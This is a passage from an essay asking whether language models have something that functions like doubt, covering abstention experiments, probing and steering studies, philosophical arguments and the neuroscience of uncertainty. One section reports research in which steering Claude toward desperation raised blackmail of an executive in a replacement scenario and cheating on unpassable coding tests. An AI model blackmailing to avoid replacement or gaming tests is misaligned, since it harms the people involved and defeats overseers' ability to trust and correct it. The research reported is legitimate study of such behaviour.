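The results are fairly consistent with this view. For GPT-4o, a curve that used only the threshold had a fit of 0.11, and adding confidence from the first phase raised the fit to 0.24. Confidence measured before the model saw any threshold therefore helped predict what it did at each one. The threshold and confidence mattered about equally.

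The models did not follow the instruction exactly, though. A perfect one would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold equalled its confidence. For GPT-4o, the switch came at roughly this point:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. At the same confidence, that threshold was about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, which came closest to following the instruction. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models treat a mistake as worse than an unnecessary abstention.

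When the researchers used GPT-4o's first-phase probabilities, abstention correlated at −0.69 with confidence and at 0.63 with the threshold. When they used its fourth-phase probabilities, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. They conclude that the fourth-phase probabilities already include the effect of the instruction. This supports Wagner and Abend's point that output probabilities are about what to write. Raising the threshold gives a model no new information about who won the award, but it lowers the probability that the model assigns to its answer.

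Gemma needed a different prompt in this phase. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. They explain that models differ in how well they follow particular instructions, and note that 13 of the 20 paraphrases produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold.

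Choosing a prompt in this way makes a strong threshold effect likely, so Gemma's result is weak evidence that models naturally respond to thresholds. It is better evidence for the role of confidence, because the researchers didn't choose the prompt for how well Gemma's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions. But the original prompt had asked for the same thing in slightly different words. If Gemma has a signal that can play the part of doubt, a small change of wording can determine whether that signal affects its behavior.

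### A second signal and an unexplained one

Token-probability confidence comes from the same distribution used to select the answer. A sceptic could therefore say that a model abstains only because no option stands out, without assessing itself. Kumaran and colleagues also measured verbal confidence, to look for signs of self-assessment. After the first phase, they showed each model the question, the options and its own answer, and had it choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

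The labels were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they were about as good as token-probability confidence at predicting abstention. For GPT-4o, the results were as follows, where 0.5 in the first column is no better than chance and the fit includes the other explanations that the researchers tested:

| Measure | Tells right from wrong | Fit to abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.746 | 0.153 |
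| Verbal confidence | 0.546 | 0.148 |
| Both | | 0.215 |

The two measures together predicted abstention better than either alone in all four models. Kumaran and colleagues interpret verbal confidence as evidence of a separate self-assessment, in which the model evaluates an answer as well as producing it. They say their results are consistent with this interpretation but don't establish it.

A simpler possibility is that a model has learned to sound cautious about certain subjects. It would then choose a lower label and abstain more on those subjects, whether or not it was likely to be wrong. We would then expect the low score for telling right from wrong. The researchers did control for the topic and wording of the questions, but the ten numbers they used captured only 23% of the variation in their representation of the questions, so they could easily have missed a habit of caution. On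 this view, a signal has to vary with the chance of error to count as doubt, and GPT-4o's verbal signal hardly does.

Probes of Gemma's network activity just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in its token-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in its verbal confidence. Probes at the end of the question, before the options, found nothing. The signal therefore depends on how Gemma processes the options, not just on the question's topic.

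Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal state. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Rescaled probabilities predicted GPT-4o's abstentions better than raw ones, with a fit of 0.153 against 0.063, and they suggest this is because rescaling gives a better view of the model's hidden confidence. But raw probabilities bunch up near 1. With two options, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost the same, and dividing the scores behind them by 4.1 turns them into about 0.75 and 0.90. This spreads out the values, which makes it easier to fit a curve to them. The researchers checked for an effect of scale by standardising both measures, but that only shifts and stretches the numbers evenly, so the bunching remains.

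Gemma's activity in the first phase, recorded before it had the option to abstain, predicted its later abstentions even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence. This leftover signal scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and still scored 0.75 when they also accounted for difficulty, subject matter and the availability of information. It is unknown what the signal represents.

The leftover signal could support either side. It might be a better estimate of the risk of error than the two measures. But a probe for whether Gemma's answer was correct, using the same activity, reached only 0.59, and whatever it found beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. So at least some of what makes Gemma abstain may have little to do with the chance that it is wrong.

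### Decoding a signal and showing that a model uses it

Probes can be misleading even when they are almost perfectly accurate. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect six states they call metacognitive, including a model's assessment of its own ability, its perception of risk and its awareness of being evaluated. In the two largest Qwen models they tested, the probes were at least 99% accurate for every state.

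For each state, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts with the same question and different introductions. To study self-assessed ability, they told a model either that it was a mathematical expert with years of experience or that it was a small model that often made mistakes. The probe then had to identify from the network's activity which introduction the prompt contained. A network has to represent the words of its prompt to respond to them, so a probe can do this perfectly even if the model does not assess itself.

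The probes' success at early layers also suggests that they were detecting wording rather than confidence. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe reading the first layer's output identified the introduction about ability 90% of the time. A probe at the same layer was perfectly accurate for another pair of introductions, which told the model either to answer immediately or to take its time. It seems unlikely that a network could have judged its own chances on a maths problem after a single layer, but it could easily have registered the word "expert".

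Li and colleagues checked whether their probes had learned features of a particular task. They trained the probes on maths problems and general knowledge questions, then tested them on a different kind of factual question, where the Qwen models' average accuracy was 81%. This shows that the probes don't depend on the type of question. But they used the same templates for the introductions in both cases, so the test doesn't show that the probes detect anything else. A better test of self-assessment would keep the prompt the same and vary whether the model was likely to be right, as Kumaran and colleagues did when they compared Gemma's activity across questions.

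Even if a probe detects the right thing, the model may not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues steered the models along the directions their probes had found. Some directions had clear effects. For example, pushing the 14-billion-parameter model towards the "expert" side raised its accuracy on school maths problems from 25% to 44%. Another direction, for the audience's expertise, separated prompts asking for an explanation for a researcher from prompts asking for one for a five-year-old. Steering along this direction alone had almost no effect, and Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode this information without acting on it.

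The researchers' own examples make this conclusion hard to accept. When the largest Qwen model wrote for a researcher, it produced a dense account of carbonate globules and magnetite grains in a Martian meteorite. For a five-year-old, it compared the meteorite to a cookie. The model must have used information about its audience. The failed test covered only the direction that the probe had found, at one layer and one strength. When the researchers added all six directions at once, the model's audience score changed by 0.85, the largest change for any state in that experiment. That result comes from only 16 questions, and the other five directions may have caused it, but it is another reason not to call the information unused.

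Failure to steer a model along a probe's direction therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the information the probe decodes, though decoding alone doesn't prove that the model uses it. Successful steering shows only that a push in some direction is enough to change behaviour. The push may put the network into a state that it wouldn't reach by itself, or may change several things at once, as the vector for Gemma probably did.

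Removing a signal tests more directly whether a model relies on it, as researchers did with the signal for whether a subject is singular or plural. A similar experiment for doubt would erase the information in Gemma's activity about its chance of error without changing its general readiness to abstain. If Gemma then abstained just as often overall, but no longer more often on the questions it was likely to get wrong, the erased signal would have been helping to determine which questions it abstained on, which is part of what doubt does.

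## The view that doubt needs feeling or a living body

Suppose researchers ran that experiment on Gemma and found that a signal for its chance of error does determine which questions it declines. Some people would still deny that Gemma has anything like doubt, because it doesn't worry and a wrong answer doesn't harm it. Four arguments support this view. Some would show only that a model can't feel doubt, while others would establish the much stronger conclusion that nothing in a model could function as doubt.

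### Doubt as a kind of anxiety

People speak of being racked or tormented by doubts, and Mace's *Function-first approach to doubt* takes such language seriously by identifying doubt with anxiety about epistemic risk. If doubt is a kind of anxiety, and language models are never anxious, then they never doubt.

Evidence for the first premise comes from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In *(Un)reasonable doubt as affective experience*, Vazard (2019) treats the doubt in OCD as a distorted form of ordinary doubt. People with OCD keep doubting and hesitating to a pathological degree. Someone might lock the front door, remember locking it, and still go back five times to check. If her doubt were only a low estimate of the chance that the door is locked, the first check should end it. Anxiety that doesn't respond to the evidence would explain why the doubt continues.

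Everyday doubt may start with feeling too. Vazard (2021), in *The Anxious Inquirer*, argues against Descartes that doubt is more often something we are "struck by" than a result of reflecting on our beliefs. A traveller on the way to the airport may suddenly doubt that her passport is in her bag before she has considered any evidence.

The OCD case can be interpreted another way. Some clinicians think obsessional doubt comes from faulty reasoning, in which a person gives more weight to imagined possibilities than to what she can see. On their account, the woman at the door would be anxious because she doubts, so her doubt wouldn't have to be a form of anxiety.

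A functionalist can also question the premise that a model is never anxious. If anxiety consisted only of the effects Newton describes, a machine could have it, and we would have to examine the machine to find out whether it did. If a defender of the argument replies that anxiety must also feel unpleasant, the argument counts only against the claim that a model feels doubt. A state that represented a possible error and prompted checking would still function like doubt.

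The functionalist still faces a difficulty, because the unpleasantness of a doubt makes it hard to ignore. The traveller can't simply decide to forget about her passport. But the models in Kumaran and colleagues' study declined to answer questions after a prompt told them to be very careful. To replace the feeling, something in a model would have to keep a question open even when nobody had asked for caution.

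### A cost to being wrong

Another argument is that anxiety helps protect a living body. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think feelings express how well a body is maintaining homeostasis, which means keeping its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits it needs to live. An animal may die if it misjudges whether a cave is empty, but DeepSeek-V3 was not harmed by getting Adam Kalai's birthday wrong.

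Seth (2025) develops a similar idea in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The brain constantly estimates the body's internal condition, mainly to control it. For example, it briefly raises blood pressure when we stand up so that we don't faint. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this control. Even single cells work to stay alive, and some nerve impulses may protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Living things therefore have a stake in their own survival at every level, unlike a computer, which doesn't rebuild its own parts.

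Defenders of machine minds can reply that software can include competition for resources. *Questioning Computationalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that intelligence may require neurons that compete for energy. The author first thought that genetic algorithms, which let candidate solutions compete and keep the best, had simulated competition for decades. The author now sees some merit in Dennett's point but remains undecided.

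A more direct reply is that errors during pretraining had consequences, because they shaped the network. Whether those past consequences count as stakes depends on what we want the idea of stakes to explain.

If stakes are supposed to explain how a signal can have the function of guarding against error, past losses may be enough. *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea in response to an environmental cue. A coral can time the release well or badly but never finds out which. Genes for good timing spread anyway. Godfrey-Smith uses the case to criticise Seth's emphasis on prediction, but it also shows that behaviour can have a function, and can fail at it, without the individual registering any loss.

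Past harms don't explain how a person adapts to new stakes. You would check a sum more carefully if the answer were the code for a bomb, whereas a coral can't adapt in a comparable way. A language model has some of this flexibility, since the models Kumaran and colleagues tested generally declined more questions when the instructions required more confidence. The models responded to a description of the standard, although nothing would happen to them if they failed to meet it.

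Even in people, the harm from a mistake doesn't have to fall on the doubter. A doctor may order another test because a mistake would harm the patient, even if it could never harm her. She may care about the patient only because she has a body that can suffer, but that doesn't show that only a vulnerable body could produce the extra caution. So this argument gives good grounds for denying that anything is at stake for a model, but weaker grounds for denying that its uncertainty could work like doubt.

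### What living matter might add

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "biological naturalism" for the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of neurobiological states. Seth uses it for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He opposes computational functionalism, which holds that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs them.

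A simulation can leave out what matters about the thing it simulates. As Seth puts it, nothing gets wet in a weather-forecasting computer. Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* quotes the philosopher Paul Thagard making the same point with ocean waves. Thagard doesn't rule out conscious simulations, but he considers it equally plausible that simulated thinking will never be conscious.

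Seth also doubts that brains have anything like software. Engineers design computers so that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine. To do this, computers must constantly correct small physical errors, which takes energy. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for computation that can't outlive the hardware it runs on. Brains use so little energy that, on this argument, any computation in them must be mortal. Copying the computation to a chip would then change it.

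The rainstorm example doesn't settle the matter, because some simulations do the real thing. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, another LessWrong post, points out that a simulated calculator really adds. The effects of doubt seem more like addition than rain, since a program that declines to name a date has really declined, and one that looks up the date has really checked. The feeling of doubt could still be like the wetness of rain, which a simulation doesn't produce.

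Functionalists often support their view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon devices, each of which responds to every input exactly as the old cell did. She behaves as before, so if she wonders whether the stove is on, she still goes back to look. It seems unlikely that her experience would vanish with a single replacement, and strange that it could fade while her behaviour stayed the same.

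Seth reports two objections to the thought experiment. The philosopher Ned Block replies that it assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on the material, her experience would change during the replacement, and she might not notice. Godfrey-Smith argues that the replacement couldn't be exact. Metabolism, electric fields and fine details of timing all affect living neurons, so a brain built from devices that lack them would work differently, and the woman would behave differently.

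Godfrey-Smith's objection threatens a functional analogy because the effects of the woman's doubt might change with her new brain. Block's doesn't, since the story assumes that all those effects survive. Either way, the thought experiment gives little support to claims about language models, because the woman's new brain preserves the organisation of her old one, whereas nobody built DeepSeek-V3 or Gemma by copying a brain one cell at a time.

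The commentaries on Seth's paper show how hard it is to say which property of life matters. Godfrey-Smith agrees that a biological view is promising but thinks Seth is probably wrong to base it on the idea that organisms minimise surprise. A male funnel-web spider can live for decades in its den, where little surprises it, but it has to leave and face the uncertainty outside to mate, so a male that always avoided surprise would have no offspring.

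Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes Seth's challenge to computational functionalism but points out that engineers could soon build many of the properties he discusses into machines. Some AI systems already use predictive processing, and some experimental chips work in continuous time, as neurons do. If one of these properties were enough for consciousness, a machine with that property would be conscious. If biological naturalists instead keep choosing whatever properties machines still lack, their theory only describes the current gaps in engineering. Kleiner suggests defining the view as the claim that no formal description captures what all conscious organisms share. This would exclude any machine built from such a description, but it gives researchers no positive property to look for in a brain. *Diverse Intelligence*, a response to Seth that draws on research into unconventional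 minds, calls it very unlikely that anyone can convincingly limit which materials can support consciousness.

Seth's argument counts mainly against felt doubt in a model. Even if he is right about consciousness, his distinctions allow a model's uncertainty to function like doubt. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation may count as real intelligence. Withholding an answer and checking it are things a system does, so they fit this definition. Seth adds that some biological forms of intelligence might always escape simulation, but he offers this as a possibility and doesn't apply it to doubt.

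### How finely to describe the role

An argument from the details of brain function is harder for functionalists to deflect, because it starts from their own view of what defines a mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the most influential argument against the identity theory had multiple realisability as a premise. This is the claim that creatures with different physical make-ups can share mental states. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some do. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, considers this much less likely than it seemed. What a part does limits what it can be made of, and neuroscientists have found that neurons do far more than send all-or-nothing electrical signals.

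One of her examples, as Seth reports, is nitric oxide, a small molecule that carries signals in the brain. It passes freely through cell membranes, so it doesn't stay within the connections between neurons. A silicon brain would need to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. Evolution has also built later functions on such details, so removing one detail could disturb many others.

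Thagard reaches a similar conclusion by considering energy use in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*. Real information processing needs energy, and the amount depends on the material. An abstract description of a computation leaves this out, but an animal can't use a method of deciding that needs more energy than the animal can get from food. The argument explains well which brains could evolve. It is weaker against systems that run in data centres, because operators can supply them with far more power than an animal could get by eating.

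If Cao is right about the details, a language model could not have the same functional state as a person in doubt. Functionalists can reply by asking how much detail belongs in the functional role. Two people who doubt that a train will come are probably in different states too, if their states are described molecule by molecule. But a description that leaves out nearly all the detail might count a thermostat as doubting when the temperature is close to its setting.

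The choice of level need not be arbitrary. Weiskopf (2020) compares the physiology of different species and argues, using examples from the early stages of vision, that different mechanisms converge on the same functional properties at several levels. In his view, the functions don't match merely because they are described vaguely. But all of these mechanisms are made of living cells, so they only indirectly support a likeness between brains and silicon.

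We can choose the level of detail at which to compare brains and models by asking which details affect the marks of doubt. If removing nitric oxide signals made a brain stop checking uncertain answers, and nothing in a model did the same job, the analogy would lose an important part. If removing them changed only the brain's blood supply, the signals would matter to a living doubter but wouldn't be part of what doubt does. Cao's argument makes it unlikely that a model shares the whole functional role of doubt. But a functional analogy can be partial, so it still holds unless the missing details are the ones that produce the marks of doubt.

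### Emotion concepts in Claude

The argument from anxiety assumed that language models lack affect. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested part of that assumption in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They looked for internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then changed them to see whether the model behaved differently.

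They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word or a direct synonym. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues. This gave them one vector per emotion, such as "calm" or "desperate".

The vectors responded to meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although nobody in the text expressed fear.

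To test whether the vectors affected choices, the researchers asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. They then steered the network with an emotion vector while it read about half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would go from choosing an activity half the time to choosing it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector, or 15% with the "hostile" one.

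Steering also affected misconduct. In one test, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. They also gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it cheated.

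| Test | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | None | 22% |
| Blackmail | Adding "desperate" | 72% |
| Blackmail | Subtracting "calm" | 66% |
| Blackmail | Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" | 0% |
| Cheating on code | Subtracting "desperate" | about 5% |
| Cheating on code | Adding "desperate" | about 70% |

When steered with the "desperate" vector, Claude sometimes cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. This is some evidence that the vectors affect more than emotional language.

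Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply Claude feels anything.

### States close to doubt

The study's list includes "skeptical", "puzzled" and "anxious" but not "doubtful" or "uncertain", so the study didn't test doubt directly. Three of its results are closely related to doubt.

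When the researchers subtracted the "nervous" vector, Claude blackmailed the executive more often and reasoned confidently, with few moral reservations. Without steering, it expressed some concern about the ethics even when it went ahead. This fits the idea that something like anxiety holds back action, but the hesitation was about whether blackmail is wrong, not whether a claim is true.

In another case, a user said that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed that the user test the claim by painting something specific, then dating and sealing it in front of a witness. With the "loving" vector added, Claude encouraged the user to treat the ability as a gift. The vector changed whether Claude questioned the claim, which is at least related to doubt. But Claude may have done this from a wish to please, without any change in how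 likely it represented the claim to be.

The third is the most suggestive. In records from Claude's training, the "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" vectors were active when the model repeatedly checked its work. In one case, it called its count of 22 words absolutely final, then decided to look at the image again. This resembles the woman who keeps going back to her front door.

The evidence is weak, however. Claude's text included remarks about second-guessing itself, so those words may have activated the vectors without the vectors causing the checking. The researchers selected these passages from the records with the highest activity. They didn't report steering with the "unsettled" vector on such tasks, or whether the vector was more active when Claude's answer was wrong. So we don't know whether the state tracks the chance of error, or whether it prompts the checks.

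### Emotion as a change in processing

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) deny that these findings amount to functional emotions. Their objection concerns function, not the lack of a body or feelings. For example, they are willing to attribute fear to a whole group of people when the group's attention narrows to a threat and its decisions speed up. If their objection is right, it counts against the analogy itself.

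According to Goldenberg and Gross, emotions both help people interpret situations and reorganise how people process information. They think Claude shows the first function only in part. They object that the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in different people and on different occasions, while Sofroniew and colleagues found a consistent vector for each emotion. To Goldenberg and Gross, that consistency looks like knowledge of what the word "fear" means.

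This objection isn't very strong. Averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single vector even if the activity varied a lot from story to story, so finding a common component doesn't show that every instance is the same. The Tylenol test also shows the kind of flexible interpretation that Goldenberg and Gross want, since changing one number altered the response.

Goldenberg and Gross's more serious objection is about processing. When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up, and the motivation to escape grows. These changes last for a while and affect what the person does next. Goldenberg and Gross see nothing similar in Claude, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. The emotion vectors influence what Claude writes, as any other feature of the context does, but don't reorganise its processing.

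A fixed structure doesn't settle this, though. The network computes its attention weights from the vectors in each layer, so adding an emotion vector could change which parts of the text it draws on. It can also write more or less reasoning before it answers, which is something like deciding more slowly or quickly. Sofroniew and colleagues don't report measuring how steering affects attention or the amount of reasoning, but they do report large changes in preferences and in cheating. These look like part of the shift in motivation that Goldenberg and Gross say is missing. The critics are right that nobody has shown a lasting reorganisation in Claude, but they go too far in saying there is none.

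Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state and didn't find one. Their vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors apply to Claude, the user and characters in stories. The researchers suggest that the network might instead use attention to retrieve emotional information from earlier text when needed.

This gap may matter less for doubt than for fear. Moon's theist has a doubt that can affect her again whenever God comes up. A model that recorded an open question early in a conversation and retrieved it before relying on the answer would have something similar, without a continuous state in between. If defenders of the anxiety account treat her doubt as a mere disposition, they have to explain why a model's disposition to reopen a question couldn't have the same role.

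## How brains process uncertainty and how models differ

Cao's argument weakens the analogy only if the details that a model lacks help produce the marks of doubt, so we need to know what those details do in a brain. Neuroscientists have mostly studied this with simple judgements, such as which way dots are moving, because these let them control how good the evidence is.

*Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* (Ma, Beck and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a hiker who wants to jump over a stream. She can jump about 2 metres, give or take 0.4, and the stream looks 1.9 metres wide, give or take 0.5. If her brain kept only the two best estimates, she would jump. But if the errors are independent and follow bell curves, she would clear the stream only about 56% of the time. To decide sensibly, her brain has to keep track of how uncertain each estimate is.

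### Spikes and probabilities

Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Many neurons in the visual system respond most to one stimulus, such as a line at a particular angle, and less to others. But a neuron's spike count varies even when the stimulus stays the same, so the spikes alone don't determine which stimulus caused them.

Ma and colleagues argue that this variability allows a group of neurons to represent a probability distribution, in what they call a probabilistic population code. Here is a simplified example with two neurons and an object that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The "left" neuron fires twice as much on average when the object is on the left, and the "right" neuron does the reverse. If the spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of random events with a fixed average rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

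odds of left against right = 2^(left spikes − right spikes)

With two left spikes and one right spike, the odds are 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. With eight and four, they are 16 to 1, or 94%. The left neuron fired twice as many spikes as the right one in both cases, but the higher total activity represents more certainty. In a large population, the activity forms a hill. The position of the peak gives the best estimate, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is inversely proportional to the hill's height.

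This code makes it easy to combine evidence. Suppose you hear a bird in a bush and also glimpse it. Your hearing locates the bird with a variance of 4 and your sight with a variance of 1, in squared degrees. If the errors are independent and you had no earlier expectation, the best estimate weights each sense by its reliability:

weight of hearing = 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.2

weight of sight = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

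combined variance = 1 / (1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8

If you hear the bird at 10° and see it at 5°, the best estimate is 6°, which is more reliable than sight alone. Ma and colleagues report that people come close to this ideal in experiments.

Neurons could do the same calculation by adding their activity. If a hill of height 5 represents the variance of hearing, one of height 20 represents the variance of sight. Adding the two hills neuron by neuron produces a hill of height 25, which represents a variance of 0.8. The brain doesn't have to work out the weights separately. Ma and colleagues proved that addition works for a broad class of noise patterns, including ones similar to those in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They also simulated more realistic neurons, which came close to the ideal even when the two cues conflicted.

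In a rival theory, the sampling-based code, neural activity at each moment represents one possible state of the world, drawn at random according to its probability. The neurons might represent the bird at 6°, then at 7°, then at 5°, and this variability over time would represent the uncertainty. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, point out that the two theories need not contradict each other. They also report that researchers who assume a population code have more often tested whether behaviour depends on the uncertainty. In one such experiment, people looked at faint striped patterns while a scanner recorded activity in their visual cortex. The uncertainty calculated from this activity correlated with how uncertain the people said they were.

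Researchers disagree about how much of the brain works this way. Pouget, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic brains*, see strong evidence that brains represent probability distributions and reason with them. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, argue that behavioural evidence doesn't yet show that the brain represents uncertainty at every stage rather than only when it makes a decision.

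Newer measurements don't settle this. In *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, researchers used brain scans to estimate which quantity a person was looking at, and more uncertain estimates tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.33). *Quantitative dynamics of neural uncertainty in sensory processing and decision-making* reports that uncertainty in the activity of a touch area of mouse brains was higher when the mice missed a signal than when they responded to it. But when the mice were supposed to hold back, the uncertainty was high whether or not they did.

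### Chemicals that change the weight of evidence

Brains also use neuromodulators, chemicals that change how large groups of neurons respond. They regulate how excitable neurons are and how readily their connections change, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Neuromodulation*. In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, Yu and Dayan (2005) proposed that two of them signal different kinds of uncertainty. In their account, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, which comes from sources we already know to be unreliable. Noradrenaline (norepinephrine) signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when events suggest that the situation has changed.

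A regular viewer of the weather forecast knows roughly how often it is wrong, and this known unreliability is expected uncertainty. If El Niño suddenly makes the forecast much less accurate, a run of failures produces unexpected uncertainty, and the viewer might start judging the weather by the clouds instead.

Both chemicals weaken connections that carry expectations from elsewhere in the cortex, while sparing or strengthening those that carry information from the senses. When their levels rise, the brain therefore relies more on new evidence and less on expectations. They also make connections between neurons easier to change, which helps an animal learn about its new circumstances.

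Yu and Dayan applied this idea to a task in which an arrow indicates where a light will probably appear. People respond faster when the arrow is right than when it is wrong, and the difference shows how much they rely on it. In the theory, this reliance is proportional to:

(1 − acetylcholine) × (1 − noradrenaline)

Both levels run from 0 to 1. If both are 0.1, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and if acetylcholine rises to 0.5, the product falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Drug experiments fit this pattern. Nicotine, which acts like acetylcholine, reduces reliance on the arrow, while scopolamine, which suppresses acetylcholine's effects, increases it.

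Now suppose there are arrows of several colours, only one colour is informative, and the experimenter sometimes changes it without warning. When the informative arrow turns out to be wrong, this might be an ordinary miss or a sign that another colour has taken over. In the theory, the brain should conclude that the colour has changed if:

noradrenaline > acetylcholine / (0.5 + acetylcholine)

Here acetylcholine represents the estimated chance that the arrow is wrong. The noradrenaline threshold for abandoning an arrow is about 0.02 if the arrow is wrong 1% of the time and 0.375 if it is wrong 30% of the time. A noradrenaline level of 0.1 would therefore be enough to abandon the first arrow but not the second.

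In one experiment, rats had to navigate a maze after the useful cues changed from spatial to visual. Those given idazoxan, a drug that raises noradrenaline, learned the new rule faster. Yu and Dayan's simulated rats did the same when their noradrenaline was 10% above normal. The extra noradrenaline also makes them more likely to infer that the rules have changed when they haven't, so they wouldn't be better learners in general.

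The drug results support the theory, but they don't directly measure how the two chemicals vary with uncertainty. A later study in people, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty*, also links noradrenaline to learning about unexpected changes, and links acetylcholine to whether people attribute a surprise to chance or to a change in the situation. Noradrenaline can also act quickly, and Dayan and Yu (2005), in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, extended their theory from changes over minutes to the brief bursts that familiar stimuli can trigger.

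Yu and Dayan's distinction roughly matches the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When an arrow has a known error rate, its errors are largely due to chance, whereas further observations could reveal which colour now matters. If Yu and Dayan are right, the brain has separate signals for two kinds of uncertainty that a single next-token distribution can't distinguish.

The neuromodulator dopamine also varies with uncertainty, but in a narrower way. Researchers taught two monkeys that different pictures meant a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of a drink two seconds later. Dopamine neurons fired a brief burst when the drink came, and the burst was larger when the drink was less expected. Some also became gradually more active during the wait. Of 188 neurons, 29% did this when the chance was 50%, compared with 9% when the drink was certain. Across all the neurons, this gradual rise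 was greatest at 50%, smaller at 25% and 75%, and absent at 0 and 100%.

The rise disappeared when the monkeys were uncertain only about whether a neutral picture would follow. Dopamine therefore seems to track uncertainty about something the animal wants, rather than doubt in general. Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Representation of Valenced and Generic Probability and Uncertainty*, scanned the brains of 41 people to separate these cases, using cues for pleasant, unpleasant and neutral liquids. This separation is needed because a signal of uncertainty is easily confused with a signal of importance.

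### Animals that bet on their own choices

Experimenters can infer how confident an animal is from the bets it makes. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, showed monkeys a cloud of moving dots and rewarded them for correctly reporting the direction of motion. On some trials, the monkeys could instead choose a smaller but certain reward. If the certain reward were worth 60% of the larger one, for example, a monkey should choose it whenever its chance of being right is below 60%.

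When the monkeys turned down the sure reward, they were right more often than when it wasn't offered. This was true even for exact repeats of the same moving dots. Their decision to take or decline the reward must therefore have depended on something that varied inside them, not just on having learned which displays were difficult.

Kiani and Shadlen recorded neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, towards the back of the brain, that become more active as evidence builds up for one direction. Their activity was high when the monkey chose that direction, low when it chose the opposite one, and intermediate when it took the sure reward. The researchers concluded in a University of Washington report that even a yes-or-no choice leaves behind "a quantity that represents a degree of belief".

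This arrangement doesn't seem to need biochemistry. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial neural network trained on a similar task with a sure reward as an option. The network learned to represent its choice and its confidence with a single variable, and the researchers compared this with the parietal neurons.

More recent work changes the account of how neurons represent confidence. In the leading theory, evidence for each direction accumulates separately until one total reaches a limit, and confidence depends on how far behind the other total is. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, reanalysed recordings from two monkeys, each covering 54 to 203 neurons at once. They trained a program to predict whether a monkey's choice was correct from neural activity shortly before it moved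 its eyes. Given one correct and one incorrect choice picked at random, the program scored the correct one higher 72% of the time. A version that used only the monkey's eye position did so 57% of the time.

The neurons for the winning direction carried more information about accuracy than those for the losing one, contrary to the leading theory. Earlier researchers had missed this because the average activity of the winning neurons always reached about the same level. Some of these neurons fire more when the dots move clearly, and others fire more after a long decision, so the differences cancel out in the average. The program's scores also showed patterns found in human confidence, such as lower confidence after slow decisions. But these monkeys had no way to report confidence, so the study doesn't show that they used this information.

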